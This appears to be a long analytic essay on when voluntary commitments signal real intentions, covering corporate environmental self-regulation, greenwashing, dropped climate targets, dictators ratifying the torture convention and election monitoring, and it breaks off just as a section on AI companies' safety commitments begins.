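Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model voluntary pollution cuts as a way for firms to deter consumers from lobbying for a stricter law. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut, and cannot reverse the cuts later. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby. If they do, the firms lobby against them and the government sets a requirement. Finally, the firms make and sell their products. The firms care only about profit, but they may still cut pollution voluntarily because a cleaner industry leaves consumers with less to gain from lobbying.

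A simplified version shows how much an indifferent firm might pay. Suppose each unit of cuts is worth 1 to a steelworks' neighbours and costs the firm 1. If the neighbours campaign, the firm spends 2 on lobbying and the law requires a cut of 8. Each unit that the firm has already cut reduces what the law goes on to require by half a unit. After a voluntary cut of v, a campaign would therefore win the neighbours another 8 − v/2. They stay at home if that is no more than k, the cost of campaigning, so the firm can keep them at home by cutting

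v = 16 − 2k.

It does so if this costs less than 10, which is what it would pay by waiting for the law.

| Cost of campaigning (k) | Voluntary cut needed | What happens | Cost to the firm | Neighbours' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | The firm waits, and the law requires a cut of 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | The firm cuts 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | The firm cuts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | Nobody acts | 0 | 0 |

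The firm does not care about its neighbours, but it spends 8 on real, irreversible cuts when campaigning would cost them 4. If campaigning would cost them 9, the firm does nothing, because they are no threat.

The neighbours benefit from the firm's self-interest. If campaigning costs 6, the voluntary cut is only half of what the law would have required, but it leaves them with a gain of 4, compared with a net gain of 2 from a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues prove that consumers always benefit when firms forestall the law, given certain assumptions about how the two sides' lobbying interacts. They also warn against making campaigns too easy. In the example, lowering the cost of campaigning from 4 to 2 leaves both the firm and the neighbours worse off, because the firm stops trying to forestall the law.

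Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not then regulate. American releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found lower releases in states with more members, after allowing for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join. Firms evidently responded to something associated with membership, but it may not have been the threat of regulation. Members are also customers and employees, and managers who live among them may share their views.

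### Responsible Care

In the model, firms cannot undo their voluntary cuts. The American chemical industry made a much looser promise with Responsible Care, which its trade association launched in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme arose after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Members of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

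King and Lenox followed about 1,500 firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of plants of similar size in the same line of business. Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their industries. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the improvement sped up after 1989 only among non-members.

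The finding that members improved more slowly is less secure than the finding that dirtier firms joined. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Firms that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help, in which case they would have improved slowly even without the programme.

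Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to address this last problem. A firm joins with all its plants, so pressure on one plant can bring the others into the programme. For instance, if local politics forced Dow Chemical to clean up in New Jersey, joining would cost the firm less, but its Louisiana plant would not be directly affected. They used such differences between plants to predict which ones would belong to member firms for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. Among 2,735 plants from 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members. Average air pollution was falling by about 6% a year, so joining would have set a plant back by roughly a year.

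Dirty firms joined more often, so an investor who took membership as a sign of a clean firm would have been wrong. It is less clear from the studies what the members wanted. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who concluded from confidential association documents that the programme was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. If so, dirty firms had the most to gain from joining and, with nobody inspecting, little reason to do more than join. But a dirty firm that sincerely wanted to learn from cleaner ones would also have joined.

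### Raising rivals' costs

Firms sometimes lobby for stricter environmental laws because they expect to profit from them. Suppose a rule adds $5 to the cost of a tonne of steel at a firm that already owns electric furnaces, and $20 at its rivals. If the price of steel rises by $12, the first firm gains $7 a tonne and its rivals lose $8. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. The first firm's added cost is real, but an observer who considers only that cost will think the firm supports the rule out of generosity.

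The best-known example is DuPont's support for phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont was the world's largest producer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned of the danger, and the company promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a hazard to health. It then spent a decade opposing regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve production.

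DuPont was still refusing to go further the following spring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, three senators challenged the company on 22 February 1988 to honour its old promise, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, but gave no date.

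Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its commercial interests. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and small producers could not match the sophisticated chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. But customers would not pay for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create the market. DuPont also had reason to favour an international agreement, which would raise its rivals' costs and could forestall a stricter American law that would not bind its European competitors.

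DuPont said it had followed the science, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The dates give this some support, because the scientific evidence changed between 4 March and the end of the month, while the economics of substitutes cannot have changed much. CFCs also made up only 2% of the company's sales (Smith 1998), so it had little reason to risk a scandal over them. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had in effect chosen substitutes in 1986, and that its managers knew the panel's findings would soon bring stricter rules anyway. Greenpeace's report *Du Pont* is harsher, citing the letter of 4 March as evidence that the company was campaigning against effective controls even after the Montreal Protocol.

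To choose between these accounts, an observer needs occasions when the science and the profits favored different actions, but there were few. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss while customers showed no interest in expensive substitutes, and according to Smith, DuPont stopped spending on substitutes. After 1985, the science and the commercial case both grew stronger. When the Montreal Protocol restricted supply, DuPont chose not to raise its prices, which looks like restraint, but the company said it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes.

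The clearest divergence came in 1990, over substitutes called HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. Environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. DuPont opposed the limits, having hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs. It also had an environmental argument, that without HCFCs its customers would keep using CFCs for longer. DuPont probably would not have led the phase-out without a profitable alternative, and the science probably largely determined when it acted. Neither point shows whether its managers also cared about the ozone layer.

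DuPont's plan brought in less than the company had hoped, because electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its substitutes and Congress taxed the windfall from restricted supply. These losses do not show that DuPont meant to make a sacrifice, since its motives depended on what managers expected at the time. Later conduct is also a poor guide to those motives. The Intercept (2018) reported from official records that Chemours, a company DuPont spun off in 2015, met the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017 to promote its own coolants and fend off greener ones, but this was almost thirty years after the decision and under different managers. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager described the business as one where "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". AI companies that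 call for regulation are also suspected of acting for commercial gain.

### Disclosing only the good news

A firm can also spend money on one visible improvement and say nothing about the rest of its environmental record. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) gives the example of Royal Caribbean, a cruise line that advertised its advanced wastewater treatment. It had installed the equipment on 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed to Alaska, where the law set stricter standards. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as this kind of selective disclosure, which creates too favourable an impression without a false statement.

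In one model, a firm has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not know the results. She can prove any result she discloses, so she cannot lie, but she can withhold results. If she reports only a success, activists may investigate, and they punish the firm if they find that she hid a failure. They do not punish a firm for failing or for disclosing nothing.

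Suppose investors value a success at 1 and a failure at 0, the manager has a 50% chance of knowing each result, and the expected penalty for disclosing a success while hiding a failure is 0.3. The table shows the firm's value to investors, minus the expected penalty, for three firms with different reputations. In each case, the manager knows of one success and one failure, and investors take into account what a firm with that reputation would normally disclose.

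| Chance that an activity turns out well | Discloses both | Discloses only the success | Says nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 | Discloses both |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.86 | Discloses only the success |
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.75 | Says nothing |

In this model, a firm with a poor reputation discloses everything. Investors already expected it to fail, so admitting a failure does it little harm, and it badly needs to prove its success. A firm with a good reputation keeps quiet because investors assume that it is doing well and has no news yet. A firm with a middling reputation benefits from greenwashing. If the expected penalty rose to 1, no firm would greenwash, but some would respond by disclosing nothing. An observer should therefore not take silence as a sign of a dirty firm or full disclosure as a sign of a clean one.

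A US government programme let electricity companies voluntarily report either their total emissions or the results of individual projects. According to Lyon and Maxwell, a study by Kim and Lyon found that participants reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose. Emissions fell at the companies that did not take part. The participants' projects may well have been real and expensive, but they were poor evidence of the companies' environmental goals.

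Outside scrutiny appears to reduce selective disclosure. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes a worldwide study which found that pressure from civil society affects how selectively companies disclose. Some companies instead understate their environmental achievements. University of Michigan News' *Brownwashing* quotes Lyon as saying that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". Growing companies and those seeking approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate.

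### Praise at the announcement

A firm that sets a target for ten years' time can be rewarded now and decide later whether to meet it. Even a firm indifferent to the environment can benefit this way if people notice the announcement and forget to check the result. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The targets ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

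| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported that they had missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

Some of the 320 firms whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones. Others had probably seen that they would fail. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for some firms from their reported emissions, and 63% of those would have missed their targets. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain the pattern.

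News media reported on only 3 of the 88 failures to meet targets, and in all three cases the firm had already admitted the failure in its own sustainability report. The twelve firms that issued press releases about their results had all met their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings after a firm failed, and no increase in shareholder proposals. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when firms first announced the targets, but the stock market had not reacted, so firms gained mainly in reputation.

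The three exceptions suggest that publicity could change this. After headlines about their failures, shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by 4–6% relative to the market over the following days. Both companies then faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two companies prove little, but only firms that admitted failure were penalised. More targets disappeared in countries that put a price on carbon or require environmental disclosure. Firms can change the terms of their own promises, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that those under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it.

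Even so, most firms reported success. Since missing or dropping a target seems to have had so few consequences for firms, the 633 that met their targets must have cared about them, had some other reason to cut emissions, or found the cuts cheap. Many probably found the cuts cheap. Success was most common in health care, finance, real estate and information technology, which emit relatively little, and least common in energy and materials. The firms reported their own results, and those with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than other firms that disclosed their emissions.

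### Where firms follow through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

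The two results are compatible. Heavy inspection raises the chance of catching a broken promise, whoever made it. An explicit threat changes who makes the promise, by bringing in plants that only want to remove the threat. An unprompted promise is therefore better evidence of a plant's intentions, for the same reason that a climate pledge can reveal more when customers pay less for it.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a nuclear power industry programme that Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry's association could report a negligent operator to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The operators may have cared no more about safety than chemical firms cared about pollution, but their promise was enforceable. Responsible Care had no outside certification before 2002, so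 the studies of its early years do not show how it performed afterwards.

Outside approval is less informative when it covers only what a company promises. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' climate targets are ambitious enough, has validated those of more than 8,500 companies. NewClimate Institute (2025) criticises this for putting very different companies in the same category. The fashion group H&M has a target to cut its emissions by 56% by 2030 and has committed to renewable electricity throughout its supply chain. Its rival Shein also has a validated target, but could meet it while more than doubling its emissions between 2021 and 2030. Validation may show that both companies were willing to go through the process, but it does not distinguish between them.

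### Missed targets and met ones

FedEx blamed part of its difficulty on the limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel. If that was the reason, the company could have been sincere about its target and still missed it. A firm can also meet a target without caring about it, because a recession reduces its output or the local grid switches from coal to wind. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) describes an October 2026 working paper in which Aldy, Toffel, Ong and Yang make a related point. They argue that finding out what a company's own commitment achieved requires separating its effect from those of regulation, subsidies and carbon prices, so falling emissions alone are not enough evidence.

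In a database of company documents from 2000 to 2024, 83% of the companies that announced a target revised it before the target year. A revision can make a target stricter or looser, so this figure does not show how many companies weakened their targets. Because targets change, anyone who asks whether a company "met its target" has to say which version they mean.

Whether a firm meets its environmental target is still some evidence of whether it is committed. Suppose an investor thinks that 30% of firms are committed, and that 70% of committed firms meet their targets compared with 55% of indifferent ones. The probability that a firm is committed is then about 35% if it meets its target and about 22% if it misses. These figures are invented, but the real gap in success rates could easily be this small, because costs, laws and luck affect both groups. The investor would learn more from what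 the firm did when its target became expensive, and whether it told anyone.

### After the reward fell

Since late 2024, many companies have faced a natural test of this kind, as climate pledges brought less political reward and in some places a political penalty. The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked banks to bring their lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the alliance started in 2021, had nearly 150 members at its peak, and began losing them after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law. The alliance relaxed its rules in 2025, but banks kept leaving, and in October the remaining members voted to close it.

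Individual companies have also withdrawn targets. Shell dropped its 2035 emissions target and weakened its 2030 one in March 2024 (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*, Carbon Brief). The meat processor JBS abandoned its 2040 net-zero target in July 2026 (Best, 2026, *JBS scraps net-zero target in review of emissions goals*). The Australian energy company Woodside scrapped key targets around the start of September, angering the campaigners quoted in The Point's *Conservation groups accuse Woodside of ‘gross negligence’*. In October, Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reported that leading banks were weakening or withdrawing their climate policies.

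These cases are not typical. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 47% of the 4,062 governments and companies it covers had net-zero or similar targets, the same share as in 2025. About 92% had kept the same or a similar status. New targets had largely stopped appearing, and some of the largest companies were quietly changing theirs.

A company that drops its pledge after the reward falls may still care about the promised cut, but not enough to bear the remaining cost. Its departure sets an upper limit on how much it cares, and that limit may be quite high if the company's costs are high. In the earlier example with four types of steelmaker, a fall in the reward from 10 to 4 drives out 50 of the 75 firms that had pledged, and half of those 50 are committed. Leaving is still some evidence against commitment, since two thirds of the original 75 were committed.

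Leaving the banking alliance is weaker evidence about a bank's goals than dropping a target. A bank that feared a lawsuit could resign and go on lending as before. Singapore's three banks said they would carry on as usual after the alliance closed, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). Such a statement is easy to make, and it may earn a bank some goodwill in Singapore. Exits also became weaker evidence as more banks left, because a bank attracts less criticism for leaving after its competitors have gone.

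Keeping a 2050 target is also weak evidence of a company's goals, since the company can retain the promise for decades before it has to pay for the last and hardest cuts. Its actions in the meantime are better evidence. In October 2025 the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics reported that banks had made little progress on climate action or had weakened it (*Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds*, 2025). None of the banks assessed had committed to end all its activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity. Four years of net-zero pledges had evidently not required banks to give up that business, so many could have joined the alliance without expecting to lose much.

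Companies that quietly keep their environmental commitments may provide the best evidence of their motives. If a bank keeps turning down profitable coal loans after it stops advertising the policy, reputation can no longer explain much of that choice. An observer would still have to rule out other reasons, such as European regulation, a contract with a large client, or a belief that coal is a bad investment. The refusals would also be evidence of the bank's current motives, which may differ from its original ones. The directors who keep or abandon a policy in 2026 are not always the ones who adopted it in 2021, and a company can lose a motive it once had.

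## Treaties signed without the intention to comply

*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) argues that some dictators sign the convention without intending to comply. On this account, they want their opponents to conclude that they will break it, unlike firms that adopt climate targets, which usually want observers to believe them.

The UN Convention Against Torture dates from 1984 and came into force in 1987. Members must make torture a crime, arrest suspected torturers who enter their territory, and either extradite them or put them on trial. A committee monitors compliance, but it can hear complaints only against members that have accepted certain optional articles.

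Among democracies, those that do not torture are the most likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture, so joining is evidence that a democracy does not torture. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, Vreeland (2008) tried to explain why the pattern is reversed among dictatorships. By one measure, no dictatorship without reported torture ratified the Convention between 1985 and 1996. In an average year, 3.4% of dictatorships with occasional torture ratified it, as did 5.8% of those with frequent torture. Learning that a dictatorship had ratified should therefore have raised the odds that it tortured frequently rather than occasionally by a factor of about 1.7.

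### How a promise can work as a threat

The Convention Against Torture does little to a dictator who stays in power, since his own courts will not indict him and foreign governments rarely arrest a sitting ruler. But a dictator who loses power may find it harder to retire abroad. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, and Britain's highest court ruled that he could face extradition to Spain for torture committed after Britain joined the Convention in 1988. Hollyer and Rosendorff infer that signing makes losing power worse for a ruler who tortures. A ruler who is determined to stay, and expects to succeed, has less to fear from signing.

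Their model has two players, a government and its domestic opposition. Holding office is worth C to the opposition and R + C to the government. R is the government's hidden type, and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The government knows R and decides whether to sign. The opposition sees the decision but not R. The opposition then chooses how much effort, e, to put into removing the government, while the government chooses how much repression, t, to use. The government survives with probability

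π = t/(t + e).

If it signed and then falls, it pays a penalty P. Its payoff is

π(R + C) − t − s(1 − π)P,

where s is 1 if it signed and 0 if it did not. The opposition's payoff is (1 − π)C − e.

Let V be what the government loses if it falls, which is R + C if it has not signed and R + C + P if it has. Its best level of repression is then √(eV) − e, and its chance of survival is 1 − √(e/V). A government with a higher R represses more and is less likely to fall. Its expected penalty is therefore smaller, and it gains more if the opposition gives up. For intermediate values of P, there is an equilibrium in which governments with R above some threshold sign and the rest do not. All governments sign if P is too low, and none sign if it is too high.

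If C is 2, some governments sign and others don't when P is between about 0.52 and 1.95. At a penalty of 1, the threshold is about 0.51, so the half of governments that most want to keep power will sign the treaty. The table shows what happens to one government on each side of that threshold.

| Government | Opposition's effort | Repression | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.25, no treaty exists | 0.40 | 0.55 | 58% |
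| R = 0.25, does not sign | 0.45 | 0.56 | 56% |
| R = 0.75, no treaty exists | 0.40 | 0.65 | 62% |
| R = 0.75, signs | 0.27 | 0.73 | 73% |

When a determined government signs, the opposition makes less effort because it expects a harder fight. It tries harder against a government that does not sign, because it infers that this government is less determined. Raising the penalty to 1.5 would leave fewer than a fifth of governments willing to sign, all of them very determined. Hollyer and Rosendorff conclude that a stricter treaty could attract a worse group of dictators and frighten their opponents more.

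Signing has two opposing effects on repression. If the opposition had not changed its effort, fear of the penalty would have raised the determined government's repression from 0.65 to 0.83, which Hollyer and Rosendorff call the commitment effect. But the opposition reduces its effort, and this information effect brings repression down to 0.73. An earlier draft (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2010) makes different assumptions: a government's hidden type is its cost of repression, and signing raises that cost. Under those assumptions, torture falls in the countries that sign.

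In the published article, signing shows that a government badly wants to stay in power, while in the draft it shows that the government finds repression easy. In both versions the harsher governments sign, so opponents learn that the rulers will fight hard but not why. Even a strong wish to keep power need not be a final goal, since a ruler may cling to office because he fears revenge.

The signature is insincere by Searle's condition, because it expresses an intention to comply that the government does not have. But nobody in the model is deceived, and the signature works as a threat only if the opposition recognizes that the government does not intend to comply.

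### The record of 129 regimes

Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the model on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, counting each leader's time in office as one regime. Of these, 74 never signed. Before signing, regimes that eventually signed were about 15 percentage points more likely than the others to receive the worst score on a three-point torture scale. On a five-point scale, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to receive one of the two worst scores. Both differences were borderline statistically significant.

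Regimes that signed also lasted longer. They lost power at about half the rate of regimes that did not sign (95% confidence interval about 28% to 94%), after adjustment for wealth, torture, legal opposition parties and other factors. When Hollyer and Rosendorff excluded regimes that had inherited a predecessor's signature, signers lost power at a little over a third of the rate of non-signers.

This comparison is somewhat biased towards the theory, because a ruler who stays in office for ten years has more chances to sign than one who falls after two. A second analysis avoids most of this problem by following regimes year by year. In the year after signing, a regime's risk of losing power was between a quarter and a third of what it would otherwise have been, though one of the four estimates was not significant even at the 10% level. Hollyer and Rosendorff acknowledge that their tests cannot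 separate the effects of signing from tougher rulers' greater likelihood of signing.

The evidence on the opposition is weaker. After signing, annual deaths from civil war fell by roughly 480 to 630, using the lower of two estimates of deaths. But this result relies on the few countries that were at war when they signed, and a peace settlement that included the signature would also have reduced the fighting. For strikes, riots, revolutions and other unrest, 23 of 28 estimates were negative, as the theory predicts, but only two were statistically significant. The 28 estimates are four versions each of seven measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 28 independent estimates would be.

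Torture fell slightly after signing in three of four estimates, but it did not stop, and the fall was significant only on the five-point scale, at the 10% level. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* reports that in an average year 83% of states that had ratified the Convention against Torture broke it at least minimally, and 42% broke it systematically. These figures include democracies, so a violation is poor evidence that a government meant to cheat when it joined.

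### Costless signatures, party pressure and mistakes

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway offered a simpler explanation. In a democracy, courts and opposition parties can punish a government that breaks a treaty, so a democracy that tortures has reason to stay out. An autocracy faces no such punishment, so it risks almost nothing by signing. This explains why torturers are willing to sign, but not why more than half of the regimes never did, or why the worst torturers signed more often than the others.

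*Dictators, Torture Conventions, and Signaling* (2010), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argued that if courts seldom try former dictators, any dictator can sign a torture convention at little risk. The signature then tells the opposition little, though a ruler criticised at a UN meeting may still find it useful to point to. Violent dictators seldom fall, so they can enjoy this small benefit safely, while weaker ones might one day face trial and so don't sign. This would explain why the toughest rulers sign and then survive, as in Hollyer and Rosendorff's data, even if the opposition never notices the treaty.

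The post also asked why a dictator who wanted to look ruthless would not just make an example of some rebels. Hollyer and Rosendorff answer that weak rulers would do the same to look strong, so early brutality would not distinguish strong rulers from weak ones.

Vreeland attributes both the torture and the signatures to the presence of legal opposition parties. In a dictatorship with one party or none, people know that dissent brings punishment, so few dissent and the government seldom resorts to torture. Where several parties are legal, the limits are unclear, some people overstep them, and the government tortures more. The same parties also press the government for concessions, and signing is an easy one to make. Of the 46 dictatorships that signed, only five accepted the articles that allow complaints by other states and by individuals.

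Dictatorships with several legal parties signed at more than twice the rate of other dictatorships. Once Vreeland controlled for parties and other factors, torture no longer had a significant effect on signing. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that torture and party competition are too closely correlated for this result to settle the matter, and that adding the other factors does not significantly reduce the estimated effect of torture. In Vreeland's published results, though, adding them lowers the torture measure's hazard ratio for signing from 1.79 to 1.19, where 1 means no effect. Some of that drop may come from missing data, since the number of countries also falls from 107 to 88.

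Vreeland thinks a closed dictatorship stays out of the treaty to show that it can and will torture, while Hollyer and Rosendorff think staying out reveals weakness. An opponent of the regime who relied on the wrong theory could badly misjudge the danger.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons sorted governments by whether they supported a treaty's aims and whether they ratified it. Sincere ratifiers support the aims and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers do not, but join because other governments are joining or to avoid criticism. "False negatives" support the aims and largely comply but do not ratify, often because of obstacles at home, such as the two-thirds majority the US Senate requires for treaties. An observer who took every refusal to ratify as a sign of bad intentions would misjudge these governments.

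Simmons called repressive governments that ratify human rights treaties "false positives". According to Hollyer and Rosendorff's *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (2012), she attributed their choice to short-sightedness, wrong expectations or mistakes in handling an uncertain future. Pinochet fits this description, though he may instead have taken a reasonable gamble and lost. His government signed in 1987 and ratified in 1988, he lost power soon afterwards, and the treaty later helped prosecutors to pursue him. Simmons and Richard Nielsen also found almost no evidence that governments receive aid, praise or other rewards for ratifying. This makes it less plausible that governments ratify to gain rewards, although a ruler may have hoped for rewards that never came.

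### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these theories can explain the same cases. Chad's ruler, Idriss Déby, signed the Convention Against Torture in 1995 while facing armed rebels, whom he repressed with widespread torture. He stayed in power, and some rebel groups made peace in 1997. Hollyer and Rosendorff interpret the signature as a threat that worked. Vreeland interprets it as a concession, noting that Chad had legalised political parties in 1992. A historian would have to find out how Déby's opponents reacted at the time to choose between the two theories. Vreeland is probably right if they had demanded the signature and then celebrated it, while Hollyer and Rosendorff probably are if it frightened them. If they hardly noticed, neither theory explains the peace.

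The timing of new rulers' signatures is similarly ambiguous. Just under 15% of the authoritarian regimes that joined did so in a year when power changed hands. Hollyer and Rosendorff point out that opponents know least about a ruler's determination at such times, so a signal is most useful then. But a new ruler may also sign to distance himself from his predecessor's crimes. Yoweri Museveni's government in Uganda signed in 1986, the year it took power.

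A better test is whether dictators respond to the size of the penalty. If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right, a dictator must believe that signing makes prosecution more likely. But their data end in 1996, two years before Pinochet's arrest, and rulers had by then seen little sign that anyone would enforce the treaty abroad. They also cite Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad whom a special court in Senegal convicted in 2016, but he fell in 1990, five years before Chad signed. He was at risk of prosecution because Senegal, where he had fled, was a member. A dictator's own signature can still matter, since several of the British judges reasoned that Chile's ratification had removed Pinochet's immunity. If insecure dictators were weighing this risk, they should have become more reluctant to sign after 1998. If they signed because it did them no harm or because political parties demanded it,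 Pinochet's arrest should have made less difference.

In 2011 Hollyer and Rosendorff expected the tendency for more repressive autocrats to ratify to be clearer for the Convention Against Torture than for other human rights treaties, because its enforcement provisions were harsher. Their 2012 study looked at how autocrats behaved before ratifying four agreements. Future ratifiers of the Convention Against Torture did torture more than other autocrats, but they were not significantly more repressive on a broader measure. The pattern was strongest, on both measures, for the Genocide Convention, which at first only required members to make genocide a crime at home. This counts against the idea that fear of prosecution separates the governments that sign from those that don't.

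Hollyer and Rosendorff also found that autocrats who had ratified half of twenty human rights agreements were less likely to lose power. About 9 in 100 would lose it in their fifth year in office, compared with 15 in 100 of those who had ratified none. The link between signing and survival extends beyond one treaty, but Hollyer and Rosendorff's explanation and Duck of Minerva's predict it equally well.

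Researchers disagree about whether the Convention changes how governments behave. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite a 2010 study by Daniel Hill, who matched members with similar non-members and found that members treated people worse after ratifying. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that such results partly reflect stricter reporting, because monitors now look harder for abuse and count more acts as abuse. After correcting for this, he found more respect for human rights among governments that had ratified the Convention. If he is right, the evidence that signatories are the worst offenders may also need to be re-examined, since it comes from similar reports.

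*Divergent Incentives for Dictators* argues that opposition parties and effective courts give dictators different incentives. An opposition party gives a dictator reason both to join the Convention against Torture and to torture, as Vreeland thought. But a dictator who faces effective courts has to consider that they might enforce the treaty once he has joined. A signature should therefore be better evidence that a ruler means to comply where courts are strong.

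On balance, the evidence that harsh dictators sign more often is stronger than the evidence that they sign to frighten anyone. Vreeland's account relies on fewer doubtful assumptions about what rulers feared before 1998, but it does not explain why political parties would value a promise that the government was likely to break. On any of these accounts, a dictator's signature is poor evidence that he opposes torture.

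### Why cheats invite election observers

Governments that rig elections often invite foreign observers. In 1989 Manuel Noriega's government in Panama admitted a delegation led by the former US president Jimmy Carter, who publicly denounced the fraud. Susan Hyde explained such invitations in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011). Governments that meant to hold honest elections began inviting observers to prove it, as aid and other benefits increasingly went to democracies. Once enough had done so, a refusal looked like an admission of cheating, so governments that planned to cheat invited observers too and hoped to get away with it.

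Suppose 40 of 100 governments hold honest elections and 60 cheat. Donors give each government aid worth 10 times the probability that it is honest. Observers always clear an honest government, but they miss a cheat's fraud 40% of the time. A government caught cheating gets no aid and loses 3 through the scandal.

While nobody invites observers, every government receives 4. When the honest governments start to invite them, a clean report is worth 10 and a refusal is worth nothing, because only cheats refuse. A cheat that now invites observers can expect

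0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

Other cheating governments then invite observers too. Once all of them have, 64 governments receive clean reports and only 40 of those are honest, so a clean report is worth only 6.25. A cheating government can still expect 0.7 from inviting observers. It was better off when no government invited them, but it would now get nothing if it refused.

All 100 governments invite observers, so the invitation no longer helps donors distinguish honest governments from cheats, even though cheats lose something by sending it. Donors have to rely on the observers' report, and a clean one raises the probability that a government is honest from 40% to 62.5%. Cheats therefore have reason to choose lenient observers, or to cheat months before the observers arrive. Long-established democracies can do without observers because few people suspect them.

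Better observers could make the invitation informative again. If they caught 80% of cheats instead of 60%, a cheat that invited them would lose 0.4 on average, even if a clean report were worth the full 10. Only honest governments would then invite observers.

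## Safety commitments by AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and, in a few cases, to stop building until their safeguards are adequate. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the companies largely judge for themselves whether they have kept them. Outsiders have to judge these promises by what the companies publish, how they word their promises, and the few occasions when a company lost something by holding to a position.

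### Scores for disclosure

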